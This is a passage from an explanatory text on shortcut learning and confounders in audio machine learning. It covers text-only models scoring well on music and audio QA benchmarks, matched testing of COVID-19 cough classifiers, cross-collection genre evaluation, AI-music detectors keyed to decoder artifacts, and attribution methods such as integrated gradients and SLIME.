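Jouaiti and Ma conclude that recording conditions may influence results across the field, though they allow that speech may contribute too. The evidence varies a lot between datasets. In DAIC-WOZ, 209 of the 275 participants are not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66. Results from silence match those from the whole recording there partly because neither are very good. TORGO has only 15 speakers, and about three were in the test set. A different three might have given quite different scores. The speech detector might also miss slurred or faint speech, which would leave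 symptoms of dysarthria in the "silence".

UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma used it to test whether a classifier could identify the recording site. It could do so from silence alone, which confirms that these features carry plenty of information about the room and the equipment. The result doesn't show a shortcut in detecting stuttering, but in any study that recorded its patients in one place and its healthy volunteers in another, a classifier could predict the diagnosis from silence.

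### Answering questions about music without hearing it

An audio-language model joins a language model to a network that processes sound, so people can ask it about a recording in ordinary words. The language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about music before it processes any audio. This creates a new kind of shortcut, because the model may be able to work out the answer from the question and the possible answers, without the recording.

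*MuChoMusic* (Weck, Manco and colleagues, 2024) is one of the main tests of such models. It has 1,187 multiple-choice questions about 644 pieces of music. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the questions from descriptions by people who had heard the music, and 222 other people checked them against the recordings. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The best of five models, Qwen-Audio, scored 51.4%, and the others scored between 21.1% and 42.9%.

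The human check established that someone who hears the music can find the right answer, but not that hearing it is necessary. Weck and colleagues did report that the models relied too much on language.

In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 11 language models that cannot process sound. Many of the models at first declined to answer, so the researchers told them to give their best guess and think step by step. Eight then scored more than 50%, and the best reached 56.4%. One of the eight, Llama 3 8B, did better than OpenMU, an audio-language model built from it.

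The comparison with audio models is not quite fair. Zang and colleagues took the audio models' scores from earlier papers, which used different instructions, because they got lower scores when they tried to reproduce those results. But the text-only models' scores are still about twice what guessing would give, and that doesn't depend on the comparison.

#### How the questions give themselves away

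Zang and colleagues give the example "Which instrument initiates the piece?", with the options synthesizer, rueful tune, acoustic guitar and vocals. Llama 3.1 70B ruled out "rueful tune" because it isn't an instrument, reasoned that guitars often begin folk, rock and pop songs, and chose acoustic guitar, which was correct.

MuChoMusic makes this kind of elimination easy. Of the three wrong options in each question, one is meant to be relevant but false, another is true of the music but doesn't answer the question, and the last is both false and irrelevant. A reader who discards the two irrelevant options can get 50% by guessing between the remaining two. A little musical knowledge would account for the rest of the 56.4%.

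Zang and colleagues also gave audio-language models random noise in place of the music. The scores fell only slightly, and one model's score rose. So these models could also use the text shortcut to get much of their score without the music.

#### Choosing wrong answers that require listening

To fix the benchmark, Zang and colleagues kept the questions, recordings and correct answers but replaced the wrong options. They define a question's *perceptual index* as the share of probability that a text-only model gives to the wrong options:

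PI = *p*(wrong options | question) / *p*(all options | question)

Suppose a text-only model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.60. The index is then 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, and the question is easy to answer without listening. If new wrong options reduce the correct answer's probability to 0.15, the index rises to 0.85. Spreading the probability evenly across the four options would give an index of 0.75.

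They built the new options in four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, reads the question, the correct answer and a description of the music, and writes many plausible wrong answers.
2. A smaller text-only model, Qwen 2.5 7B, sees the correct answer among three of these and assigns a probability to each option.
3. The most probable wrong answer goes through to the next round, and the process repeats until four are left.
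4. Each question is then asked four times, leaving out a different one of the four wrong answers each time.

The average index rose from 0.427 to 0.861, and text-only models dropped to about chance. Audio-language models now also dropped to chance or below when given noise instead of music, so any score above chance with the music must have come from the sound.

An index of 0.861 is higher than random guessing would give, so the new questions mislead a text-only model. They will tend to mislead an audio model too when it is unsure of what it hears. The revised benchmark therefore tests whether a model can hear well enough to reject a plausible wrong answer, which is harder than naming an instrument. Some questions may also be flawed because DeepSeek-V3 had only a written description. If that description left out a synthesizer, an answer marked wrong could be right.

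Music experts can do the same job by hand. According to *PianoBench* (2026), experts wrote all the questions and options for the HumMusQA benchmark, then answered them blind to find wrong options that were too weak. This takes a lot of effort, and the resulting benchmark has 320 questions on 108 tracks, according to *MUB* (2026). Automatic methods still leave clues. *Music I Care About* (2026) generates questions about almost any piece of music, and models that received noise or nothing scored lower than usual but still above chance. The paper suggests choosing the wrong options as Zang and colleagues did.

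### Text-only scores on general audio benchmarks

The problem extends to benchmarks that cover speech and everyday sounds as well as music. In *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025), the text-only model Gemma 3 27B scored 48.3% on one of them, MMAU, where random guessing would give 25.7%. Some models that had the audio scored lower. The paper recommends comparing audio models with text-only models rather than with guessing.

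A text-only model shows what can be answered from the questions alone, but not how a particular audio model behaves without sound. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, measured both. They tested eight audio-language models (counting two modes of Qwen3-Omni separately) and the text-only language model each was built from. To test the audio models without sound, they left the audio out entirely instead of using a silent recording, as earlier researchers often had, because silence can itself disturb a model's answers.

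| Average score | MMAU | MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| Original language model, text only | 37.4% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| Audio model, no audio | 44.6% | 34.2% | 36.0% |
| Audio model, with audio | 68.6% | 56.5% | 50.0% |

Foo and colleagues divide the score without audio by the score with it, and report that models keep 60% to 72% of their performance. This ratio overstates the problem, because guessing alone would account for a good part of any score. If we first subtract the score expected from guessing from both, the models keep about 45% of their advantage over guessing on MMAU, 29% on MMAR and 42% on MMAU-Pro, which is still a lot for a test of hearing.

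Individual models also differ widely from the averages. On MMAU, DeSTA-2.5 scored 65.2% with audio and 28.1% without it, so it could answer very little from the text alone. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 75.0% with audio and 60.9% without it. The language model inside Audio Flamingo 3 had scored only 45.5% before its audio training, so that training made it much better at answering without audio, perhaps because the training questions resembled those in the benchmark. Audio Flamingo 3 is about ten points ahead of DeSTA-2.5 on the usual score, but audio raised its score by only 14.1 points, compared with 37.1 for DeSTA-2.5.

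For the music questions in MMAU, the average accuracy was 65.9% with the whole clip, 64.6% with half of it and 47.1% with none. A person can often recognise an instrument or a genre in a few seconds, so it isn't necessarily a fault that half a clip is enough, though it would be in a question about how a piece develops.

Foo and colleagues report that, among the questions a model answered correctly only when it had audio, just 3% to 4.2% needed the entire clip. They counted a question as not needing the entire clip if the model answered it correctly from at least one fragment. This criterion is too loose, because a model that guessed independently on each of five fragments would get at least one right 76% of the time. Guesses about the same question are not independent, so luck probably has a smaller effect, but the true share of questions that need the entire clip could still be well above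 4%.

The eight models have at most 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so these results may not apply to the largest commercial systems. *MedMosaic* (2026), a benchmark of medical audio, reports a test without audio on three models, including the commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 60.5% with the audio and 38.1% without it. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 24.1% with the audio and 21.0% without it. This small drop does not necessarily mean that the model relies heavily on the text, because its score with the audio was already low.

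### Whether a model takes the shortcut

These text-only scores show that a model can pass a benchmark to some extent without listening, but not how it gets its answers when it has the recording. Someone who knows a lot of folk music could often guess that a song starts with an acoustic guitar. Their score without audio would be just as high even if they went entirely by ear when given the recording.

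Comparing answers question by question gives a little more information about whether models use the sound. In the tests by Foo and colleagues, models answered between 22% and 30% of the questions correctly with audio but not without it. Apart from some lucky guesses, those correct answers must have depended on the sound. The models answered another 26% to 40% correctly both ways, and for these it is unclear whether they used the sound, the text or both.

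DeSTA-2.5 does little better than chance on MMAU without audio, so it needs the recording, but it could still be using the wrong part. Weck and colleagues guarded against one confounder by leaving low-quality recordings out of part of MuChoMusic.

A more direct test is to make the audio and the text point to different answers. A researcher could keep the question about the first instrument but swap in a piece that begins with a synthesizer. A model that uses the audio should change its answer, while one that relies on the text will still choose the guitar. This test also avoids unnatural inputs such as noise or silence.

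*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) applies this idea to emotion in speech. In its benchmark, LISTEN, the words and tone of voice suggest the same emotion in some cases and different emotions in others. The benchmark also has a text version and a part that tests only vocal cues other than words. All six models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the words more than the voice. They did best in a text condition where the words strongly suggested the emotion, and much worse when they had to judge from the sound.

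Words are a good clue to how someone feels, and an assistant should use them. But they are a confounder in a test of whether a model can detect sarcasm from the voice, or distress in someone who says that everything is fine.

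## Matched samples and new recording conditions

Researchers can avoid giving a model unfamiliar inputs, such as noise or silence, by selecting test recordings carefully instead of altering them. They can balance the test set so that a suspected confounder no longer correlates with the label, or they can test on recordings that somebody else collected.

### Coughs, speech and COVID-19

During the pandemic, many researchers tried to detect COVID-19 from coughs or voices. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found that by July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence that this was possible. Performance is usually measured by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen infected person a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 44 of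 the papers reported results above 0.90.

As part of the UK government's pandemic response, Coppock and colleagues collected recordings from 67,842 adults, of whom 23,514 had tested positive for COVID-19. Each volunteer read out "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea", breathed out sharply three times and coughed. The volunteers came from two sources. Test and Trace, the national testing service, mostly tested people because they had reported symptoms. REACT, a survey of how common the infection was, drew people at random from the register of NHS patients and supplied a larger share of uninfected volunteers.

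Because of this recruitment, symptoms were much more strongly associated with infection among the volunteers than among the public. About 96% of the infected volunteers had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected ones. For the general population, Coppock and colleagues assume 65% and 20%. Predicting infection only from whether a volunteer reported any symptoms would have given an AUC of 0.85. The best neural network, trained and tested on the spoken sentence with a random split, reached 0.846. The two figures may be this close by chance, but a score of 0.846 in this sample is not evidence that the network detected anything beyond signs of illness.

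#### A worked example of matching

*Matching* means choosing participants so that the confounder is equally common in both groups. The left half of this table shows the study's proportions scaled to 1,000 volunteers. The right half shows the largest subset of those volunteers with equal numbers from both groups in each row.

| | Infected | Uninfected | Infected, matched | Uninfected, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
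| Symptoms | 334 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| No symptoms | 13 | 478 | 13 | 13 |

Labelling everyone with symptoms infected and everyone else uninfected is correct for 334 + 478 = 812 of the 1,000 volunteers, or 81%. In the matched sample, it is correct for 175 + 13 = 188 of 376, or 50%. A detector that picked up a sound specific to the virus and correctly classified 70% of the people in every cell of the table would score 70% both times.

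Matching discards 624 of the 1,000 people here and raises the share with symptoms from 51% to 93%. The test now mostly measures whether a model can tell COVID-19 from other illnesses.

In the real study, Coppock and colleagues matched people much more finely. They put two people in the same group only if they shared a recruitment channel, gender and ten-year age band, and gave the same answers about cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and having any symptom at all. They then took equal numbers of infected and uninfected people from each group, which gave a test set of 907 of each.

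#### Scores before and after

The study's abstract compares a score of 0.846 on the random split with 0.619 on the matched test set, but those scores come from networks trained on different training sets. All four scores below come from the same trained network.

| Test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard, with some places, ethnicities and first languages kept out of training | 0.800 |
| Later recruits, who joined after 29 November 2021 | 0.818 |
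| Matched | 0.619 |
| Later recruits, matched | 0.621 |

In the first two rows, the network kept its high score on people from new places and on people who joined months later. Both groups had come through the same recruitment process, so the new data still contained the confounder, as the later Ballroom recordings did. These results would have reassured most researchers. The score dropped only when Coppock and colleagues broke the link between symptoms and infection.

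Matching the volunteers in the training set as well as the test set barely helped, with an AUC of 0.635 on the matched test set and 0.604 on the matched later recruits. Because the matched training set was only a fifth the size of the standard one, this is weak evidence that there was nothing more to learn.

An AUC of 0.62 is still better than guessing. Because matching balances only what has been measured, the remaining performance could come from the infection or from an unmeasured confounder, such as the room or an unreported symptom. To investigate, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's sound measurements with those of the most similar uninfected person and retested a simpler classifier. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55. They expected 0.50 if the classifier had been using only a sound peculiar to COVID-19, so they suspect some unmeasured confounding but call the result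 inconclusive. The remaining 0.05 above chance might also reflect a real effect of COVID-19 that other illnesses share, since an uninfected person with a bad cold may sound like someone with COVID-19.

#### Whether a cough is a confounder

Coppock and colleagues treat a cough as a confounder, even though COVID-19 causes coughing, because of how they intend the classifier to be used. They wanted it to detect a sound that the infection causes, that people can't notice for themselves, and that would improve screening. Anyone can report a cough on a form, so a classifier that detects coughs adds little to a questionnaire. But for passive monitoring, or for people with a reason to lie on the form, an audible cough could be part of the intended signal, and matching on it would remove useful information.

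They also compared audio directly with a questionnaire. They resampled the volunteers to resemble the general population, with symptoms in 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected. A model using only reported symptoms and personal details such as age and smoking reached an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for the audio network. The symptoms model also did better when 10% or 30% of the uninfected had symptoms, and again on another team's dataset (0.81 versus 0.68). Shimon, Shafat and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence enabled preliminary diagnosis for COVID-19 from voice cues and questionnaires*, had found a similar result early in the pandemic, with 80% accuracy from coughs and vowels and 83% from six questions.

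Combining audio with symptoms raised the AUC from 0.757 to 0.787, a small gain but far too large to be chance in a sample of this size. The title's "no evidence" therefore seems a little strong. It fits better with the paper's estimates of infections prevented per test, in which neither the symptoms model nor the combined one was best under all the assumptions tried about how common and contagious the virus was.

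### Testing genre classifiers on another collection

Testing on an independent collection doesn't require a list of suspected confounds, as matching does, because a new collection differs from the old one in many ways at once, including ways nobody has thought of. Bogdanov, Porter and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-collection evaluation for music classification tasks*, ran such tests on a large scale with AcousticBrainz, a community database that held measurements of over three million recordings.

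They tested five genre classifiers, each trained on a different dataset. For the new ground truth, they grouped Last.fm tags into 16 broad genres and matched these to each classifier's labels. The table shows results for recordings with a single genre that the classifier could have named, leaving out duplicates, which gave about 240,000 to 290,000 recordings per classifier. "Balanced" accuracy gives every genre equal weight.

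| Training dataset | Balanced accuracy, own dataset | Balanced accuracy, AcousticBrainz | Plain accuracy, AcousticBrainz |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTZAN | 75.7% | 13.0% | 13.3% |
| MABDS, from an online music community | 43.5% | 18.4% | 28.4% |
| ROS, chosen by a musicologist | 87.6% | 52.5% | 50.5% |
| MAGD, with labels from the AllMusic guide | 47.8% | 48.3% | 59.6% |
| TAG, with labels from Last.fm and beaTunes | 47.9% | 53.0% | 59.5% |

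The GTZAN classifier scored much higher than MAGD in the first column, which would have favoured choosing it, but it did little better than guessing on the new recordings. Much of the apparent improvement of about 12 points for MAGD and TAG in the last column comes from the large amount of rock in the collection, which both recognised fairly well.

#### Why the drop doesn't name its cause

Accuracy may have dropped because a shortcut, such as recognising artists, stopped working. The three classifiers that lost accuracy were all trained without an artist filter, while MAGD and TAG, whose scores held up, were trained on only one recording per artist.

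The labels may also mean something different in the new collection, where the grouping of tags put ragtime and free jazz in the same genre. TAG had an advantage because some of its training labels came from Last.fm, as the test labels did. The score also depends on how the classifier's labels are matched to those in the test. MAGD has no "classical" category, and it labelled 66% of the classical recordings jazz. When Bogdanov and colleagues counted recordings like these as errors, MAGD's balanced accuracy fell from 48% to 27%, although the classifier hadn't changed.

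Finally, the recordings themselves may differ in style or in how they were recorded and stored. MAGD and TAG again had an advantage, since their training examples also came from AcousticBrainz. A classifier could rely on sensible cues in one collection and still fail on a second because it has older music or different file formats.

The pattern of errors is more informative than the size of the drop. Over the whole of AcousticBrainz, the GTZAN classifier labelled 90% of recordings jazz, and the MABDS classifier labelled 81% electronic, although electronic music made up only 6% of its training data. Disagreement about what counts as jazz could not explain so large a share, and a lack of artists familiar from training would not push nearly every recording into one genre. A technical mismatch between the files seems more likely, but Bogdanov and colleagues did not test for one. Separating these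 explanations would require changing one thing at a time, for example by converting GTZAN's recordings to the new collection's formats or having one group of listeners label samples from both collections.

### Detecting AI-generated music

A detector of AI-generated music can be nearly perfect on its own test set for reasons unrelated to musical quality. Darius Afchar and his colleagues at the streaming company Deezer worried about such confounders before they trained a detector. If the human music in a dataset is mostly classical and the generated music is mostly rap and pop, a classifier can succeed by recognising classical music. If a generator always exports the same kind of MP3, a classifier can learn to recognise the file format.

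Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, therefore matched the sound itself. Many music generators first compose a compressed description of the music, then use a *decoder* to turn it into sound. The researchers compressed 25,000 human-made tracks and rebuilt each one with nine decoder settings from four families. They saved each copy at the original's bitrate and kept all versions of a song in the same part of the split. An original and its copies have the same melody, singer, room and genre, so this design balances even unmeasured confounders, which Coppock and colleagues could not do with people.

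A fairly simple neural network distinguished original music from rebuilt copies with 99.8% accuracy, using less than a second of music at a time. It was trained only on human music and these copies, but it also flagged 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from MusicGen, a system that generates music from text. MusicGen uses one of the decoders used to make those copies, so this result shows only that the network can detect a familiar decoder in new music.

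#### The trace that a decoder leaves

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025) explains how a decoder can leave such a clear trace. The compressed description has far fewer values per second than the finished sound, so the decoder has to expand it. A common type of layer inserts zeros between the values and smooths the result with a short filter. Inserting zeros repeats the signal's spectrum at multiples of its original sampling rate. The signal inside a network usually has a strong constant part, which appears as a peak at 0 Hz, so copies of this peak appear at those multiples.

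If a layer receives *f* values per second and expands them *k* times, the peaks fall at

0, *f*, 2*f*, … , ⌊*k*/2⌋*f*,

where ⌊*k*/2⌋ is *k*/2 rounded down. A layer that expands 2,000 values per second to 8,000 produces peaks at 0, 2,000 and 4,000 Hz. The smoothing filter is usually too short to remove them all, and each later layer copies them again. Their positions depend on the network's design and not on the music it has learned from. A simple linear classifier that used only these peaks scored above 99% in several tests. According to Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, networks of the same design had peaks in identical places even after training on different music collections.

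#### Re-encoded tracks and unfamiliar generators

Afchar and colleagues then re-encoded their test tracks at a low bitrate. Overall accuracy fell to 73.8% for MP3, 64.6% for Opus and 58.4% for AAC, while accuracy on the original human music stayed above 99%. Nearly all the new errors were rebuilt tracks that the network labelled real. When they trained a detector on one family of decoders and tested it on another, it missed nearly all the rebuilt tracks in almost every case. They infer that the network detects particular traces and labels a track real if those traces are absent. Further training on the altered tracks, or on tracks from a new decoder, restored high accuracy.

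Later work has found similar limits. *The AI music arms race* (2025) studied 30,000 tracks, 10,000 from an older research dataset and 20,000 generated. According to Dugelay and colleagues' summary, resampling alone changed the answers for a large share of the AI tracks in every system tested, including a commercial one. They built a detector that looks for the same pattern of peaks at any playback speed, and report that it stays nearly perfect when the speed changes. But they trained it on AI and human tracks from unrelated sources, without the protection of the paired design. Restricting the detector to narrow peaks makes a genre shortcut less likely but doesn't rule it out.

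*MusicDET* (2026) pairs each of 25,000 real clips with rebuilt versions, because differences in genre, instruments and encoding can otherwise confound the comparison. In *MUSEBENCH* (2026), Deezer's peak-based detector reached 97.6% balanced accuracy in the default test, but altered tracks and music made jointly by people and AI could affect detectors substantially. The trace also varies between instruments. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) compared real and generated parts below 5 kHz and found a visible difference for guitar, a very slight one for vocals and essentially none for bass.

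#### Shortcut or intended signal

Unlike the hum in the earlier archive example, the decoder's trace comes from the generation process itself. Afchar and colleagues set out to detect the decoder used for a music sample "independently of its musical content", so the trace is the intended signal. The detector is unreliable because re-encoding removes the trace, but that doesn't make the trace a shortcut. The length of the silence in synthetic speech is a more doubtful cue.

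Detecting that audio has passed through a neural decoder is different from detecting that nobody composed or performed the music. Every "artificial" track in Afchar and colleagues' training set began as human music, so their detector is supposed to flag a human performance that has passed through a decoder. If a machine wrote a song and a band then recorded it, the detector would have no decoder trace to find. For a platform that wants to know who made the music, the trace is a confounder that usually correlates with the answer. *Beyond Artifacts* (2026) proposes detecting synthetic songs from properties of the music instead, which is closer to that question but brings back the risk of learning genre or style.

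### Matched samples, second collections and real use

Comparing original and rebuilt tracks gives the strongest evidence here of what a detector uses, because the tracks in each pair differ in little besides the decoding. The matched COVID-19 test is the next strongest, but it controls only for the factors the researchers listed. Neither shows what error rates to expect in use, because the mixture of cases in a matched set is deliberately different from the one a detector would meet in practice.

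The mixture of people or recordings in a collection can greatly affect the results. Among the volunteers in the COVID-19 study, about 66% of the people with symptoms were infected. In Coppock and colleagues' illustration of a general population with 2% infected, 1,000 people would include 13 infected and 196 uninfected people with symptoms, so only about 6% of those flagged by a question about symptoms would have the virus. A second collection gives a realistic figure only if its mixture resembles that of the people or recordings the system will be used on.

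Data from actual use has the right mixture by definition, but it usually lacks ground truth. Such data still revealed a gross fault in the GTZAN classifier, since 90% of recorded music is clearly not jazz. It would not reveal the generated tracks that a detector misses, because the platform would label them as human-made until someone discovered their origin by other means.

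## Attribution over waveforms and spectrograms

The tests so far compare a model's performance on whole sets of recordings, and most of them require researchers to suspect a particular cue in advance, such as silence, infrasound or a cough. *Attribution* takes a single recording and scores each part of it by how much that part contributed to the model's output. Researchers usually show these scores as colours on the waveform or spectrogram, and colour in an unexpected place may suggest a confounder that nobody had thought of.

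The best-known discovery of this kind came from photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two image classifiers that were good at recognising horses. The first, a neural network, had its highest attribution scores on the horse and its rider. The second, an older type of classifier, had its highest scores in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" answers but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

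Researchers outside music adopted this paper's phrase "Clever Hans predictor" for what Sturm had been calling a "horse". The coloured map only suggested that the tag mattered, but the two edits provided evidence that the classifier relied on it.

### The input gradient

The simplest attribution score is the *gradient*, which is how fast the output changes when one number in the input changes very slightly and the others stay the same. One backward pass through a neural network computes the gradient for every sample of a waveform or every cell of a spectrogram. A *saliency map* is a picture of these values.

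A gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in the input, which can differ from how much the input contributed to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, *x*, whose output equals *x* up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything larger. Raising *x* from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at 2 is zero because the output has stopped rising. A singing detector already at maximum confidence could behave the same way. Making the voice slightly louder or softer would not change the output, so the gradient would give the voice no credit.

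### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this by comparing the input with a *baseline*, a second input that represents the absence of evidence. Their method, *integrated gradients*, has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline, such as a black image.
2. Make a series of inputs that change gradually from the baseline into the real input.
3. Compute the gradient at each of them.
4. For each number in the input, average the gradients and multiply by the difference between the real value and the baseline value.

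For a model *F*, an input *x* and a baseline *x*′, the score of the *i*th number is

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice, 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral well enough. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in output.

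The scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called *completeness*, but there is more than one reasonable way to divide this total. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path. Another method switches the inputs from their baseline values to their real ones one at a time, averages over the possible orders, and gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". They prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several other sets of axioms also identify integrated gradients as the only solution, but that each set fixes the type of attribution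 and the path in advance.

#### Whether silence is neutral

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline to which the model gives a score near zero. Silence, the obvious audio counterpart of a black image, doesn't always meet this condition. Müller and colleagues' detectors learned from a dataset in which long silences indicated real speech, so a silent file might get a high score for "real".

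The formula makes this worse because it multiplies each score by the difference between the recording and the baseline, so any part of the recording that equals the baseline scores exactly zero. With a silent baseline, a stretch of digital silence would always score zero, even if the detector relied on nothing else. Someone reading the map would see colour on the speech and conclude that the detector was working properly.

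An input of all zeros is silence for a waveform or for a spectrogram that stores plain magnitudes. But many systems convert the magnitudes to decibels and subtract the training set's average, so a zero stands for a sound of average level. Suppose a spectrogram cell is at −50 decibels, the training average is −30 and near-silence is −100. If the model's output rises by 0.01 per decibel, the cell's score is −0.2 compared with the average and +0.5 compared with near-silence. Both scores are correct, because the cell is quieter than average but louder than near-silence. An attribution map of a decibel spectrogram is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report the baseline.

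### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts at the output of a network and works backwards. It takes the score for the chosen label as the total amount of "relevance" and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. If *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j* in the layer above, the basic rule is

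*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ.

Relevance propagation divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons, it passes 0.6 to the first and 0.2 to the second. A lower neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons above it. The total stays the same at every layer, so the input scores add up to the output. An input with a negative score counted against the label. Researchers adapt the rule to different kinds of layer, so two relevance propagation maps may come from somewhat different calculations.

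Sundararajan and colleagues object that the results of relevance propagation depend on how a network is built. Two networks can give the same output for every possible input but have different internal connections, and relevance propagation may then give them different maps. This matters if the aim is to find out which parts of a recording affect the answer, since the same parts affect both networks' answers.

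An input's contribution is usually its value multiplied by a weight. A waveform sample of zero then gets zero relevance whatever the network has learned, so this method can miss silence, just as integrated gradients can with a silent baseline.

### Occlusion and Grad-CAM

*Occlusion* covers one patch of the input at a time and records how much the output changes. It is easy to understand and needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes many runs, and the result depends on the patch size and on what replaces the patch.

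*Grad-CAM* uses a layer inside a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors over its input. For each detector, that layer holds a coarse map of where the pattern occurred. Grad-CAM weights these maps by the gradient of the output and adds them up. This takes little compute, but the result is blurry because the maps have far fewer cells than the spectrogram.

### Surrogate models

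A *surrogate model* is a simple model that researchers fit to a complex model's answers near one input and then read as an explanation. The most common method for making one is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2017), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis*, adapted it to audio and called their version SLIME. It works as follows:

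1. Divide the recording into segments of time, bands of frequency, or blocks that cover a range of both.
2. Make many altered copies, switching a random selection of the segments off in each by setting them to zero.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the model's output from which segments were on, giving more influence to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Read the weight of each segment as its contribution to the answer.

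Suppose a three-second recording, split into one-second segments, has singing in the first two but not the third. A detector outputs 1 if segment 1 or segment 2 is present, and 0 otherwise. Three segments give only eight possible masks, so we can try them all and weight them equally.

| Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Detector's answer | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 0 | 0.25 |
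| off | off | on | 0 | 0.25 |
| off | on | off | 1 | 0.75 |
| off | on | on | 1 | 0.75 |
| on | off | off | 1 | 0.75 |
| on | off | on | 1 | 0.75 |
| on | on | off | 1 | 1.25 |
| on | on | on | 1 | 1.25 |

Because the masks are balanced, the weight of a segment is the average answer with it on minus the average with it off. Segment 1 has a weight of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and so does segment 2. Segment 3 has a weight of 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. The intercept is the value with everything off. Since the average answer is 0.75, the intercept is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25.

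These weights correctly show that the third second doesn't matter and that the other two matter equally. But removing just one of those two from the full recording doesn't change the answer, so covering one segment at a time, as in occlusion, would give all three a score of zero. SLIME's weights would also move towards zero if it gave much more influence to the copies closest to the original. If only the full recording and the three copies with one segment missing counted, every answer would be 1 and every weight would be 0.

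The weights also don't show how the segments combine. A detector that needs singing in both segments changes its answer when either one is removed, but it gets the same weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Only the intercept changes, to −0.25.

This could easily mislead someone checking a model for shortcuts. Suppose segment 1 is the music, segment 2 is an electrical hum, and either is enough for the model to give the right label. The model would label a recording by its hum when the music was unfamiliar. But removing the hum from a recording that has both would not change the label, which might suggest that the model ignores the hum.

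### Singing detectors

Mishra and colleagues used SLIME on three systems that decide whether an excerpt contains singing. Two of the systems summarised the spectrum of one second of sound. One passed the summary to a decision tree, and the other to a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. The tree was right 71.4% of the time and the forest 76.3%, on a test set in which 57.5% of the excerpts had singing.

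The researchers cut each second into ten segments of 100 milliseconds and picked the three that most influenced the answer. In some excerpts, the tree's segments had strong instrumental onsets as well as singing, so the researchers suspected that it was responding to the instruments. To check, they chose two excerpts that both systems had correctly labelled as singing, but in which singing filled only part of the second.

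| Segments with singing | Decision tree's top three | Random forest's top three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 6, 5, 3 | 0, 2, 6 |
| 6 to 9 | 0, 4, 6 | 6, 9, 8 |

In each excerpt, only one of the tree's three segments contained singing. Three segments picked at random from the ten would include an average of 1.2 with singing. Five of the forest's six segments contained singing, though its accuracy was only about five points higher than the tree's.

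Mishra and colleagues conclude that the tree "fails to generalise", but two excerpts from a single song are not enough to show that. They did not remove the instrumental onsets to see whether the tree's answers changed, or test it on another collection. The tree's inputs were also medians and standard deviations over the whole second, which a sudden gap changes wherever it falls. An instrumental segment could therefore get a large weight because of the gap left by removing it.

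For the third system, a convolutional network, the researchers divided 1.6 seconds of spectrogram into 24 blocks. In their example, the singing stopped after 0.9 seconds. They turned the three most influential blocks back into sound and heard singing in all of them, while the blocks that counted against singing all came from after the first second. This is the result one would hope for, although it again comes from one excerpt.

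With 24 blocks there are almost 17 million possible masks, and the researchers tried 2,000. Repeated runs on the same excerpts did not always select the same blocks, though the results became more stable with more masks. Using 10,000 masks took about five minutes per explanation on their computer. *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (Mishra, Benetos and colleagues, 2020) found that SLIME's explanations of a singing detector also depended on what replaced the masked parts. *On the Veracity of Local Model Agnostic Explanations* (2021) reports that LIME can miss the features most relevant to an audio classifier's prediction.

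### Spoken digits and the speaker's sex

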